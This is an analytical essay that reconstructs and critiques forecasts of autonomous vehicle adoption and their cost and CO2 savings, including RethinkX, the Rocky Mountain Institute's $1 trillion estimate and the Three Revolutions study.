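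The simulation also has no launch date, so households can buy Level 4 as soon as they are willing to pay the price. By 2025, between 5% and 19% of the simulated fleet has it, but in reality almost no cars did. High cost alone does not explain the gap. The World Economic Forum reports that Level 3 and Level 4 systems typically cost $7,000 to $10,000, while the simulated price in 2025 is about $14,000 even when prices fall at the faster rate. The comparison is rough because a system's cost differs from its retail price. Still, the equipment seems to have become cheaper about as fast as optimists hoped, and drivers still could not buy a car that used it to drive itself around a city.

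### Calculating when a ride beats owning a car

RethinkX expects households to stop buying cars, so its forecast hardly depends on what they would pay for an autonomous one. In its own research, issued in 2017, it forecast that autonomous vehicles would account for 95% of US passenger miles (miles that people travel) by 2030, on the condition that this is "within 10 years of regulatory approval".

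RethinkX's argument rests on cost. It calculated that a ride would cost four to ten times less per mile than buying and running a new car, and two to four times less than running a car the household already owns. The second comparison matters more because, if it held, people would have a reason to abandon cars that still worked, and the slow turnover of the fleet would no longer limit how quickly they switched. RethinkX expected Americans to abandon nearly 100 million cars and the number of passenger vehicles to fall from 247 million to 44 million.

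Most of the cost advantage comes from heavy use. RethinkX assumed that each fleet vehicle would drive at least ten times as many miles as a private car, or roughly 100,000 miles a year, and would last 500,000 miles. Suppose a vehicle costs $50,000. A private owner who drives it 11,000 miles a year for 15 years pays 30 cents a mile over 165,000 miles. A fleet that drives it 500,000 miles in five years pays 10 cents a mile. Private owners cannot get the same benefit from a durable car, because at 11,000 miles a year it would take 45 years to wear out. Insurance and finance also cost less per mile when a vehicle covers more miles in a year.

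RethinkX then added a feedback loop in which lower fares attract more riders, more riders justify more vehicles, and waiting times fall, while owning a car becomes more expensive and less convenient. In its forecast, adoption therefore accelerates instead of following the gradual path of air bags or hybrids. Others had reached similar conclusions. Hars, whom Bansal and Kockelman place at the very optimistic end of opinion, wrote in 2014 that Level 4 vehicles would make 90% of all trips by 2030.

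Such feedback is possible in principle, but it can't start without the cost gap. RethinkX expected Americans to travel 6 trillion passenger-miles in 2030 at a total cost of $393 billion, or about 6.6 cents each. All About Industries, a trade news site, cites a McKinsey estimate that a robotaxi ride now costs around $8 a mile and could cost $1.32 by 2035. If 1.4 people share each ride, as in Waymo's Californian records, the 2035 cost is 94 cents per passenger-mile, 14 times RethinkX's figure for five years earlier. The same article also suggests that owning a car could stop making economic sense for half the people in a major city if robotaxi costs keep falling, which is a far more limited claim than RethinkX's 95% of all American travel.

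The fleet also seems too small for the travel it would provide. If all 44 million vehicles drove 100,000 miles a year, they would cover 4.4 trillion miles. To deliver 95% of 6 trillion passenger-miles, they would need to average 1.3 passengers per mile driven, including miles driven empty. Waymo's vehicles in California averaged about 0.75. At that rate, the country would need 76 million fleet vehicles, which would drive more than twice as many miles as all American vehicles do now.

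The approval condition makes the forecast hard to test. RethinkX's summary does not define approval, and in the United States no single decision lets driverless cars operate everywhere. The ten years end in 2030 if they began with the Phoenix service in 2020, or in 2033 if they began in August 2023, when California's utilities regulator let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco. If approval means permission to operate throughout the country, the ten years have not started, and the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. The fairest year to test it is probably 2030, because RethinkX gave that date for the 95%, the 44 million vehicles and the savings of $1 trillion a year that it promised American households.

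### Forecasting sales model by model

Companies that sell market data forecast which car models will offer which features and how many of each model will sell, then use these figures to calculate a share of sales. Carmakers and parts suppliers buy the forecasts to plan production, so a realistic number for the next decade is more useful to them than a vision of 2050.

The research company IHS, whose automotive business is now S&P Global Mobility, published an early forecast in 2014. Boston Consulting Group, which advises carmakers, made one in 2015 and later worked with the World Economic Forum on the 2025 paper. All four forecasts give a share of new vehicles for 2035. The first two figures are quoted from Bansal and Kockelman, not from the original forecasts.

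| Forecaster | Year published | Share of new vehicles in 2035 | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHS | 2014 | about 9% | self-driving vehicles |
| Boston Consulting Group | 2015 | about 10% | Level 4 vehicles |
| S&P Global Mobility | 2023 | under 6% | any Level 4 function, including parking |
| World Economic Forum with Boston Consulting Group | 2025 | about 4% | Level 4 in personal cars |

The forecasts have fallen more in number of vehicles than in percentage share. IHS expected sales of nearly 12 million self-driving vehicles in 2035, or 9% of the total, which implies a world market of about 130 million. S&P's share of a market of about 90 million is fewer than 5.4 million vehicles. Boston Consulting Group's forecast share has fallen by more than half in ten years, although the newer figure excludes robotaxis.

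These forecasters were always less optimistic than some others. According to Bansal and Kockelman, a 2014 study by the research firm Navigant forecast that autonomous vehicles would make up 75% of US light-vehicle sales in 2035, or around 18 million. Those two figures don't fit together, because 18 million is 75% of 24 million, and Americans now buy fewer than 18 million new vehicles a year in total.

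S&P Global Mobility expects most of the growth to come from systems that keep a human involved. It forecast that Level 2+ and Level 3 would make up at least 31% of new vehicles worldwide by 2035, more than five times its figure for Level 4.

The World Economic Forum combines several of the methods above in its forecast, weighing consumers' trust and what they would pay against the state of the technology, regulation and the readiness of the companies and cities involved. The Forum worked on the paper with Boston Consulting Group and quotes executives from Bosch, Volvo and the Turkish carmaker Togg in it.

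The paper tests how far each of these factors could move the 4%. A technological breakthrough would raise it to 7.5%, while regulators restricting the cars after serious accidents would reduce it to 0.5%. The test changes one factor at a time, but even if all five went well and their effects added up, the share would be 12.5%, only slightly above Boston Consulting Group's central forecast in 2015.

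If Level 4 cars' share of sales rose steadily from zero in 2025 to 4% in 2035, and cars were replaced as slowly as they are in the United States, only about 1% of vehicles on the road would be Level 4 by then. Autonomy could spread faster among lorries. The World Economic Forum expects nearly 30% of new American lorries for medium-distance routes between freight depots to be autonomous in 2035.

Robotaxis need separate treatment because each one drives so many miles. The Forum's paper forecasts large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. If operators bought 800,000 a year, S&P's upper limit for 2035, and kept each one for five years at 55,000 miles a year, they would have 4 million robotaxis covering 220 billion miles annually. That would be about a fifteenth of what Americans drive now, though robotaxis would make up less than 1% of world vehicle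 sales.

Opinion about robotaxis has recently become more hopeful. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, 2026) reports that momentum is returning after years of disappointment, citing commercial launches in several cities, better reliability and lower costs. Opinion about private autonomous cars has not recovered in the same way, and McKinsey's experts pushed their date back again in 2025.

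## How did the Rocky Mountain Institute reach $1 trillion and one gigatonne?

The Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI) made this claim twice, with different inputs. It first appeared in an online RMI article, *How the U.S. Transportation System Can Save $1 Trillion*, whose full title adds savings of 2 billion barrels of oil and a gigaton of carbon emissions a year. RMI later cited the article at a web address dated 12 March 2015. A RenewEconomy reprint, *US transportation system can save $1 trillion*, credits it to Jonathan Walker, Greg Rucks and Jerry Weiland. Johnson and Walker (2016) published a fuller version that September, *Peak Car Ownership*, with a cost table, an adoption curve and a projection of CO2.

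Both texts cover only the United States, and the trillion dollars comes from the same sum:

saving = (cost per mile of a private car − cost per mile of the new service) × miles that switch

The two costs were 59 and 15 cents in 2015, and about 80 and 30 cents in 2016.

### The 15 cents from Ann Arbor

The estimate of 59 cents a mile is typical. AAA, the American motoring association, put the cost of a sedan driven 15,000 miles at $8,946 in 2012, or 60 cents a mile.

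The 15-cent figure comes from a study of Ann Arbor, Michigan, by Columbia University's Earth Institute. Lawrence Burns, a former head of research at General Motors, led the study. According to Columbia's summary, State of the Planet's *The Future of Transportation*, 18,000 shared driverless vehicles could serve all of the city's car owners, with a vehicle arriving within two minutes of each request. Users would pay $2 a day, compared with $21 for a car of their own.

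Burns (2012) calculated the $2 figure step by step in *Reinventing the Automobile*, a set of slides made during the study. He counted 200,000 private cars in the Ann Arbor area, each in use for about an hour a day.

1. Owning and driving a car costs $50 a day, including the driver's time at $25 an hour.
2. If the car drives itself, the owner can use that hour for something else, and the cost falls to $25.
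3. If people share a fleet instead of owning cars, they need fewer vehicles and parking spaces, and the cost falls to $7.
4. If most of the vehicles are small, with one or two seats, the cost falls to $2.

The fourth step is the weakest. Acton (2015), a blogger who worked through Uber's economics in Pittsburgh, complained that such studies compare a tiny electric fleet car with an ordinary petrol car and then credit the difference to sharing. A private owner could buy the tiny car too. Sharing does have some advantage here, because a household with one car has to choose it for its most demanding trips, while a fleet can send a different vehicle each time. But many American households have two cars and could already make one of them tiny.

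It also matters a great deal which step the 15 cents belongs to. Burmeister, Engels and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Vehicles for a Sustainable City*, a paper by graduate students at the University of Michigan, cite the same research but put the Ann Arbor fleet at around 40 cents a mile. The likeliest explanation is that 40 cents is the cost with ordinary cars and 15 cents the cost with small ones, since the ratio is roughly that of $7 to $2. (It isn't a perfect explanation, because the students credit part of their saving to smaller vehicles.)

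RMI did not say how many miles its $1 trillion figure covered, and it said that public transport would contribute to that total. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year at the time. If all those miles switched to the service, a saving of 44 cents a mile would come to $1.3 trillion. If the service cost 40 cents a mile instead of 15, the saving would fall to 19 cents a mile, or $570 billion. Both totals also assume that a fleet could serve the rural United States as cheaply as a compact university city, where the next passenger is usually close by.

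Burns later made his own national estimate in Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy* (2017), by which time Waymo was one of his clients. He estimated that the cost per mile would fall from $1.50 to $0.25, and multiplied the saving by 3 trillion miles to get nearly $4 trillion. His figure is much larger than the institute's mainly because he includes the value of travellers' time, which the institute left out.

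### The cost table of 2016

Johnson and Walker replaced the borrowed 15 cents with their own estimate for 2018, the year they expected automated services to begin. This is their table in cents per mile, with three of the smaller lines combined.

| | Private car | Ride-hailing with a driver | Automated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay | – | 133 | – |
| Ride-hailing company's share | – | 40 | 40 |
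| Depreciation with age | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Depreciation with mileage | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Parking | 16 | – | – |
| Fuel | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Maintenance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Insurance, financing, registration | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Fleet management | – | – | 8 |
| Autonomous hardware | – | – | 8 |
| **Total** (before rounding) | **82** | **204** | **86** |

The driver's pay is by far the largest item, and removing it brings the price of a hailed ride down to about the cost of owning a car. But this saving contributes nothing to the trillion dollars, because most Americans drive themselves and have no driver's wages to save. In 2018 the automated service would have cost them 4 cents a mile more than owning a car.

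High mileage favours the fleet. Johnson and Walker assumed that a private car drives 11,500 miles a year and a fleet car 70,000. The private car loses about $3,000 in value a year through age alone, or 26 cents a mile. The fleet car wears out after 280,000 miles, or four years, before its age matters. Parking adds another 16 cents a mile for the private car. The fleet pays $155 a month per vehicle for parking, which comes to less than 3 cents a mile and which the table includes under fleet management.

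Age and parking account for half the cost of the private car, and both figures are open to dispute. The table includes $155 a month for parking, an average price in American cities, in the cost of every private car. A household with a driveway and a free space at work pays nothing for parking, so its car costs 66 cents a mile, well below the cost of the automated service.

As for age, Acton put the loss at only $50 a month for a three-year-old Honda Civic worth $12,000. That is a fifth of Johnson and Walker's figure. New cars lose value much faster than used ones, so which estimate is right depends on whose car the service replaces. Acton was writing a year before their report, and against the Columbia study, but his comparison applies to both:

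- The owner pays $130 a month in fixed costs and 22 cents for each mile.
- The fleet pays 28 cents for each mile because its insurance costs more. It also drives two empty miles for every three with a passenger, which brings the cost to 47 cents per paid mile.
- The two are equal at $130 ÷ $0.25 = 520 miles a month.

The average American car is driven over 900 miles a month, so on these figures most owners would spend less by keeping theirs, even if the fleet paid no drivers and made no profit. If insurance became free, the break-even point would rise to 937 miles, roughly the average. Acton therefore expected people outside dense city centres to keep owning cars.

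The two calculations differ most in how many empty miles they assume. Johnson and Walker used 10%, a figure from the Columbia study, and Acton used 40%, a figure from New York's taxis. Burns thought that central dispatch could cut the empty miles of Manhattan's taxis from 0.60 to 0.05 for each mile with a passenger. At 10%, empty running adds only 3 cents to the cost per mile in the table. At the 46% that Waymo's vehicles averaged in California, the automated service would cost about $1.20 a mile instead of 86 cents.

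### From 86 cents to 30

Since the service would begin at about the cost of a private car, the whole saving depends on how costs change afterwards. Johnson and Walker projected that an automated ride in an electric sedan would cost 84 cents a mile in 2018, 51 cents in 2025, 36 cents in 2030 and 33 cents in 2035, while the cost of a private car would rise slightly to 87 cents. They attributed the fall to cheaper electric cars, smaller vehicles and overheads spread over far more miles, but gave no table like the one for 2018.

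Their other figures allow a rough reconstruction of the projected price. Of the 86 cents a mile, 40 go to the ride-hailing company and 46 to the vehicle and its upkeep. They expected the autonomous hardware to fall from $28,000 a vehicle to $2,700 by 2035, saving about 7 cents a mile, and electric cars to save about 6 cents more. Those savings reduce the 46 cents to 33, which is the entire projected price, so nothing is left for the company. Smaller vehicles might free a few cents, but the projection still requires the company's share to fall from 40 cents a mile in 2018 to a small fraction of that.

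Other estimates are far higher. Whitmore (2024), in a dissertation on shared autonomous vehicles as part of public transport in south-western Pennsylvania, calculated a cost of $0.77 to $0.90 per passenger-kilometre, or $1.24 to $1.45 per passenger-mile. This is over four times the institute's figure, although a service for areas with poor bus service will cost more than one in a busy city. McKinsey estimates $1.32 a mile for a robotaxi ride in 2035.

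Johnson and Walker did not state the mileage behind their "over $1 trillion" either. The figure fits their forecast that automated services would take 70% of the market by 2035, since 70% of 3 trillion miles is 2.1 trillion miles, which at $0.50 a mile comes to $1.05 trillion. With the same mileage, a few other plausible inputs give much smaller totals.

| Private car, per mile | Automated service, per mile | Saving on 2.1 trillion miles |
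|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 30 cents | $1.05 trillion |
| 64 cents (parking is free) | 30 cents | $0.71 trillion |
| 59 cents (the 2015 figure) | 30 cents | $0.61 trillion |
| 80 cents | 51 cents (the projection for 2025) | $0.61 trillion |

Between the two texts, the institute doubled its estimate of the new service's cost. The $1 trillion figure stayed the same because the institute also raised its estimate for the private car by over 20 cents. The parking charge is roughly equal to most of that increase.

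### From an Austin survey to 70% of travel

The adoption curve begins with a survey of Austin, Texas, reported in *Assessing Public Opinions of and Interest in New Vehicle Technologies* (2016). Between October and December 2014, Bansal, Kockelman and Singh questioned 347 residents, whom they reached through neighbourhood associations, and weighted the answers to match the city's population. At $1 a mile, 13% of respondents said they would rely entirely on shared autonomous vehicles, and another 28% said they would use them at least once a week. At $2 a mile, the figures fell to 3% and 12%.

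Johnson and Walker turned these answers into a national market share in four steps.

1. They assumed that the weekly users would make half of their journeys this way. Half of 28% plus 13% gives 27% of Austin's travel.
2. They scaled the result down for other cities, because market research classed 49% of people around Austin as early adopters but only 29% of Americans. Across 26 metropolitan areas, this gave services a potential $123 billion a year, about a fifth of what people there spend on transport.
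3. They assumed that the service would launch by 2018 and then grow as fast as UberX, Uber's cheaper service, had in its first 20 or so cities. That would give it about 10% of the US mobility market by 2025. If only a few warm states allowed driverless cars, it would still reach 3%.
4. They extended the faster path along an S-curve towards a ceiling of 80%, the proportion of Americans who live in urban areas. The curve reaches 70% in 2035.

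The first step requires a large assumption. Someone who takes one return trip a week in a robotaxi is a weekly user, but Burns's figures for Ann Arbor imply about 26 trips a week for each car. If the weekly users made only two of those 26 trips by robotaxi, the share would be 15% instead of 27%. The survey answers are also guesses, because nobody in Austin had tried such a service.

Uber's growth is also a poor guide to how fast a robotaxi fleet can grow, because Uber signed up people who already had cars, while a robotaxi company has to finance every vehicle. Johnson and Walker did not expect a shortage of vehicles, because Ford had just promised to mass-produce driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021.

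The fourth step has a clearer economic argument behind it, which RethinkX also used a year later: people will give up even a nearly new car once a ride costs less than running it. Johnson and Walker's projected costs cross that line between 2025 and 2030. They also compared their curve with the spread of colour television, which it matches closely. The shape of the curve follows from the numbers already given, and a standard S-curve that passes through 10% in 2025 and 70% in 2035 is

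share in year t = 80% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.39 × (t − 2030)))

The projected share grows fastest in 2030, when it reaches 40%. A five-year delay would reduce the 2035 share from 70% to 40%, and the saving that year, at 50 cents a mile, would be $600 billion. With a ten-year delay, the share would be 10% and the saving $150 billion. Johnson and Walker acknowledged that slower progress would postpone the result, but they thought the market would probably reach the same size eventually.

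### The gigatonne

The oil and carbon figures in the 2015 article are inconsistent. According to RMI, American cars burn about 2 billion barrels of oil a year and emit about 1.5 gigatons of CO2. A barrel is 42 US gallons, and burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of CO2, so burning 2 billion barrels of petrol releases about 0.75 gigatonnes, half the article's figure. Saving all of that petrol could not cut exhaust emissions by a gigatonne, even if clean electricity replaced it. Counting the emissions from producing and refining the oil would bring the saving closer to a gigatonne, but would not explain the 1.5 gigatons.

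The mileage also suggests a lower total. Driving 3 trillion miles at 27 miles per gallon, the figure in the 2016 cost table, would emit about 1 gigatonne of CO2. At 22 miles per gallon, it would emit 1.2 gigatonnes. RMI's own post about the 2016 report, *Why Peak Car Ownership in 2020 Isn’t So Farfetched*, also gives a lower figure, putting the emissions of personal vehicles at "over 1 billion tons". Yet the claimed saving stayed at about a gigatonne, which was two thirds of the emissions of American cars in the 2015 estimate and nearly all of them in the 2016 one.

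Johnson and Walker projected a cut of "almost a gigatonne per year in the late 2030s". They assumed that 85% of automated vehicles would be electric by 2025, and that by 2035 the grid's carbon intensity would fall to two-sevenths of its 2015 level, a projection from the institute's own book *Reinventing Fire*. They did not give the intensity in grams. If the grid emitted a round 500 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2015, the sum for one mile is:

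- A petrol car at 27 miles per gallon emits 330 grams.
- An electric car that uses 0.34 kilowatt-hours, their figure for a Tesla Model 3, causes 49 grams on a grid at two-sevenths of 500, or 143 grams per kilowatt-hour.
- The saving is 281 grams.

Saving a gigatonne at 281 grams a mile requires 3.6 trillion miles, more than Americans drive in total. The 2.1 trillion miles that automated services would take over in 2035 save only 0.59 gigatonnes, or 0.75 gigatonnes if the cars they replace get just 22 miles per gallon. Johnson and Walker measured the cut against emissions in 2015, so they could also count improvements to the remaining petrol cars. But to reach a full gigatonne, emissions from those cars would have to fall by about 70% for reasons unrelated to autonomous fleets.

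The institute's boldest claim is that emissions would still fall if travel doubled, adding 3 trillion miles a year. This claim is better supported than the gigatonne figure. On the cleaner grid, the extra miles would add about 0.15 gigatonnes if electric cars drove all of them, leaving 0.44 of the 0.59 gigatonnes saved. On a grid still at 500 grams, the extra miles would push emissions 0.17 gigatonnes above where they started. To prevent that rise, the grid would have to become only a fifth cleaner, at about 400 grams.

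Doubling travel is not an extreme assumption. Burmeister and colleagues cite an estimate that private autonomous cars could increase travel by 30–150%, though they consider the top of that range aggressive. Johnson and Walker were confident that congestion would fall even with twice the traffic, because studies showed that autonomous vehicles could at least triple the number of cars a road can carry. That increase seems unlikely while people still drive 30% of the miles in the same lanes.

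### How much of this needs autonomy?

Nearly all of the carbon saving comes from replacing petrol with electricity. The table shows the change in emissions if different vehicles took over the same 2.1 trillion miles from petrol cars, using the figures above. Johnson and Walker expected smoother automated driving to save 1 cent in every 9 spent on fuel, so the petrol robotaxis burn 11% less fuel per mile.

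| Who drives the miles | If 10% of fleet miles are empty | If 46% are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol robotaxis | 0.01 gigatonnes less | 0.45 gigatonnes more |
| Electric robotaxis | 0.58 less | 0.50 less |
| Private electric cars with human drivers | 0.59 less | 0.59 less |

In petrol robotaxis, empty miles would use up almost all of the fuel that smoother driving saves, even if there were no more of them than Johnson and Walker assumed. Private electric cars do slightly better than electric robotaxis because they drive no empty miles.

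The institute's case for autonomy as a climate measure is therefore indirect, and depends on fleets switching to electric cars sooner than private owners. High mileage gives fleets a financial reason to go electric, and they replace their cars about every five years, against ten to fifteen for private owners, so electric cars would account for most miles sooner. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the financial incentive was small at first. Johnson and Walker estimated the saving at $1,019 per vehicle in 2018, or 1.5 cents a mile, after the cost of chargers and two replacement batteries. Part of that saving is unpaid fuel tax. Acton put Pennsylvania's fuel tax at 70 cents a gallon, so the tax on a petrol car driven 70,000 miles a year at 28 miles per gallon would be $1,750. He expected states to charge electric cars as much for using the roads, which would eliminate the 2018 saving.

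Johnson and Walker expected electric power to save more than $4,000 a year per vehicle by 2030, or $200 billion a year for a fleet of 50 million. At 70,000 miles per vehicle, that fleet would drive 3.5 trillion miles a year. A fleet of 30 million would be enough to drive 2.1 trillion miles, and the saving from electric power would be $120 billion. Electric power therefore accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of the trillion dollars. Most of the rest has to come from using each vehicle heavily, which makes sense only if the vehicles need no paid drivers.

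The institute does not seem to have recalculated either total since. RMI's *Thought Leadership*, a page about its work on transport, lists press coverage of the 2016 report and repeats that car ownership could peak "as soon as 2020". The institute's later research is more cautious about what automation would do by itself. Fitzgerald and Li (2019), in *Driving a Shared, Electric, Autonomous Mobility Future*, warn that autonomous vehicles will worsen pollution if they are not electric, and congestion if people don't share them or governments don't regulate them. They found that Americans had hardly begun to pool rides, and that ride-hailing had increased congestion in some of the denser cities. They also expected electric cars to become as cheap as petrol ones within five to ten years, which would give private owners a reason to switch as well. A robotaxi would save less CO2 by replacing an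 electric private car than by replacing a petrol one.

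## How did the Three Revolutions study reach $5 trillion and an 80% cut in CO2?

The Rocky Mountain Institute estimated what robotaxis could save in one country. In *Three Revolutions in Urban Transportation*, published in May 2017, Fulton, Mason and Meroux made a similar estimate for all the world's cities. They also asked what would happen if people bought their own autonomous cars instead of sharing them. Fulton and Meroux worked at the University of California, Davis, and Mason at the Institute for Transportation and Development Policy (ITDP), a New York non-profit that promotes public transport, walking and cycling.

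Besides the saving of $5 trillion a year, the Three Revolutions study estimated that electric cars, automation and sharing would together cut CO2 in 2050 by more than 80% compared with its baseline. By the study's figures, automation alone contributes little to either saving. Most of the CO2 cut comes from electric cars, and all of the money saved comes from sharing, public transport and denser cities.

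### The model

Fulton and colleagues built a spreadsheet of urban passenger travel from 2015 to 2050, excluding freight and journeys between cities. They took their starting data and growth rates from the International Energy Agency's Mobility Model. They divided the world into eight regions: the United States, western Europe, China, India, Brazil, the rest of the Americas, Africa with the Middle East, and the rest of Europe and Asia.

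For every type of vehicle in every region, the spreadsheet links travel to the number of vehicles:

passenger-kilometres = vehicles × kilometres per vehicle × load factor

Three Revolutions then calculates emissions from the vehicle-kilometres, as other savings estimates do. It calculates the total cost by multiplying the passenger-kilometres for each type of transport by an average cost.

The researchers assumed, rather than predicted, how many people would own cars or share rides in each scenario, then used a spreadsheet to calculate the consequences.

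### Three versions of 2050

In the baseline, the urban population grows from 4 billion to 6.5 billion and becomes much richer, and the number of urban cars rises from about 750 million to 2.1 billion. Nearly all of them burn petrol or diesel and have human drivers. The researchers doubted that roads could carry so many cars without gridlock.

In the "two revolutions" scenario, households still buy their own cars, but by 2050 almost all new cars are electric and most are autonomous. In the leading countries, autonomous cars rise from about 10% to 90% of sales in roughly ten years. "Is this likely? Perhaps not," the researchers wrote, though they thought it possible if the cars were good enough and cheap enough.

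The "three revolutions" scenario adds sharing, broadly defined. Robotaxis and minibuses replace most private cars, and passengers often share rides with strangers. Governments also build more public transport, cycle lanes and pavements, and cities grow more compactly.

Fulton and colleagues gave the main results for 2050 in the study's press release. The sales figures below come from the study itself.

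| Worldwide, urban travel in 2050 | Baseline | Two revolutions | Three revolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 per year | 4.6 gigatonnes | 1.7 gigatonnes | 0.7 gigatonnes |
| Cost per year | $13 trillion | $14 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Cars | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.5 billion |
| New cars sold per year | 135 million | 135 million | 60 million |

The baseline cost of $13 trillion is about $2,000 for each person living in a city.

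### The assumptions about driving

A handful of assumptions produce most of the differences between the scenarios:

- Owners of autonomous cars travel 10–15% more, because time in the car bothers them less. Empty errands add another 5%, for a total of 15–20%.
- Shared autonomous cars cause no such increase, because passengers pay for every trip.
- The average American car trip carries 1.8 people in the three-revolution scenario, compared with 1.3 in the other two.
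- Trips are 10–15% shorter in the three-revolution scenario than in the baseline, because cities are more compact.
- A shared car drives about five times as far each year as a private one, and its owner replaces it after four to six years instead of 20 to 25.
- Automation adds $10,000 to the price of a car in 2030 and $5,000 in 2040.

The American figures show how much each assumption about travel contributes. If car travel in the baseline is 100:

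1. In the two-revolution scenario it rises to 115, the researchers' figure for 2050.
2. In the three-revolution scenario, making trips 12.5% shorter reduces it from 100 to 87.5.
3. Carrying 1.8 people instead of 1.3 reduces it to 87.5 × 1.3 ÷ 1.8 = 63.
4. The researchers put the final level at about half that of the two-revolution scenario, or 57. Public transport, walking and cycling therefore have to remove another 6.

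The higher load factor accounts for more than half of the reduction in car travel. If cars still carried an average of 1.3 people, car travel would be about 80 instead of 57. Raising the average by half a person would require a large change in behaviour. In the study's example, the share of trips with a single occupant falls from 80% to 50%, and the share with three people rises from 10% to 30%.

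The assumption that shared cars induce no extra travel is doubtful. A follow-up article, *Three revolutions in urban passenger travel* (Fulton and Compostella, 2018), estimated that driverless electric services could cut the cost of a hailed ride by 70% or more. People would probably take more rides at that price, even though they would still pay for each one.

### Which revolution cuts the CO2?

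The three-revolution scenario emits 3.9 gigatonnes less CO2 than the baseline, a cut of 85%. The two-revolution scenario saves 2.9 of those gigatonnes, or about three quarters. Sharing, public transport and planning save the remaining 1.0.

Autonomy contributes very little to the 2.9 gigatonnes. Fulton and colleagues assumed that an electric car uses about 50% less energy per kilometre than a similar petrol car, and that an autonomous electric car uses 60% less. So if the petrol car uses 100 units, automation lowers the electric car's use from 50 to 40. Driving 15–20% farther raises it to between 46 and 48. The net saving is 4–8%, and the researchers expected people to buy larger, more comfortable autonomous cars, which would cancel some or all of it.

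The Three Revolutions study concluded that autonomous cars without electrification or sharing would not reduce CO2 emissions by 2050. *How to Combine Three Revolutions in Transportation for Maximum Benefit Worldwide*, a summary from UC Davis's transport institute, says emissions might even rise.

The split between electrification and sharing varies widely by region. The table shows the press release's figures for 2050, in millions of tonnes of CO2, and the last column is calculated from them.

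| | Baseline | Two revolutions | Three revolutions | Part of the cut that two revolutions achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 664 | 156 | 72 | 86% |
| Western Europe | 483 | 67 | 32 | 92% |
| China | 778 | 254 | 115 | 79% |
| India | 479 | 259 | 108 | 59% |

Sharing and public transport matter most in India because they avoid car trips. In 2017 India's power stations emitted so much CO2 that switching those trips to electric cars would have saved little, if anything.

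These percentages also depend on counting electrification first. Taking a petrol car off the road saves more CO2 than taking off an electric one, so sharing appears to save less once all the cars are electric. The 2017 study has no scenario with sharing but without electrification, so we can't calculate from its figures how much the order matters.

A later one can. Fulton, Reich and colleagues, in *The Compact City Scenario* (2021), used the same modelling tool, this time without autonomous cars. They tested rapid electrification and compact cities separately as well as together, and added up the CO2 from fuel and electricity between 2020 and 2050:

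| Scenario | Total CO2, 2020–2050 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 119 gigatonnes |
| Rapid electrification only | 75 gigatonnes |
| Compact cities and public transport only | 86 gigatonnes |
| Both | 60 gigatonnes |

If electrification is counted first, it saves 44 gigatonnes and compact cities add 15, or 25% of the total. If compact cities are counted first, they save 33 gigatonnes, or 56%. The three-quarters share for electrification in the 2017 study therefore comes from the order that favours electrification most. Compact cities also make the result less dependent on power companies. When the researchers assumed slower progress on the grid, emissions rose by 8 gigatonnes with rapid electrification alone, but by only 1 with compact cities alone.

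### Where the $5 trillion comes from

The $5 trillion saving depends entirely on people sharing rides, using public transport and living in more compact cities. The two-revolution scenario, which has electric autonomous cars without these changes, costs $1 trillion a year more than the baseline. Adding them in the three-revolution scenario cuts costs by $6 trillion a year, to $5 trillion below the baseline.

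The extra $1 trillion comes mainly from higher car prices. The researchers expected electric drive and automation together to add about $10,000 to the price of a car in 2050. With 135 million new cars a year, that comes to $1.35 trillion. More driving adds to the cost, while cheaper energy and fewer paid drivers offset part of it. At $1 trillion for 2.9 gigatonnes, the CO2 saving would cost about $345 a tonne. Because the totals are rounded to the nearest trillion, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $700.

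Most of the saving in the three-revolution scenario comes from having fewer cars, roads and parking spaces. The number of cars falls by three quarters, but sales fall by only 56% because shared cars wear out sooner. If a car costs about $30,000, selling 75 million fewer would save $2.25 trillion a year, a little under half of the $5 trillion. Energy contributes much less to the saving. In 2021, Fulton and colleagues attributed about 53% of the cost of urban travel to making vehicles, 28% to infrastructure, 10% to running transport systems and only 9% to fuel and electricity.

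The 2021 study also shows that the saving does not require autonomy, since it finds the same $5 trillion with a driver in every car and bus. The baseline and rapid electrification scenarios both cost about $15 trillion a year in 2050, while both scenarios with compact cities cost about $10 trillion. Public transport, mostly large buses, replaces more than half of the car travel that is cut.

Autonomy had a larger role in the 2017 version, because robotaxis provided much of the transport that buses provide in the later version. The three scenarios cost almost the same in 2030, because most shared rides would still have drivers, who are expensive, and the savings come later.

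### The policies that have to work

To fill the shared cars, Fulton and colleagues proposed charging for every kilometre driven, with higher fees for vehicles that carry fewer people. Governments would also discourage or restrict empty trips and private ownership of autonomous cars. They would end free street parking, stop requiring developers to build parking spaces, and allow denser housing near public transport.

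The spreadsheet contains none of these policies. The researchers assumed that governments would find policies strong enough to raise the American load factor from 1.3 to 1.8, but did not work out how large a fee would be needed. If the policies failed, the result would look more like the two-revolution scenario, with lower emissions but no financial saving.

Cheap driverless rides also give passengers less reason to pool. In an example from Fulton and Compostella, sharing cuts an expensive fare from $15 to $10, but a cheap one only from $3 to $2. They also assume that a pooled ride takes ten minutes longer and that a passenger's time is worth $7.50 an hour, so the delay costs $1.25. Sharing therefore leaves a passenger $3.75 better off on the expensive ride but 25 cents worse off on the cheap one.

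They also estimated that in San Francisco in 2025, a pooled driverless ride would have "little advantage" over riding alone, even before accounting for people who dislike sharing a car with strangers. They found that someone who already owned an electric autonomous car would see it as the cheapest option, because most people ignore the purchase price when choosing how to travel. A government that wanted people to pool would have to make riding alone more expensive, which would cancel part of the fare cut from automation.

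### What the totals leave out

The $13, $14 and $8 trillion figures cover vehicles, fuel, drivers, transport companies, roads and parking, but not congestion, crashes, noise, the health effects of air pollution, climate damage or the value of people's time.

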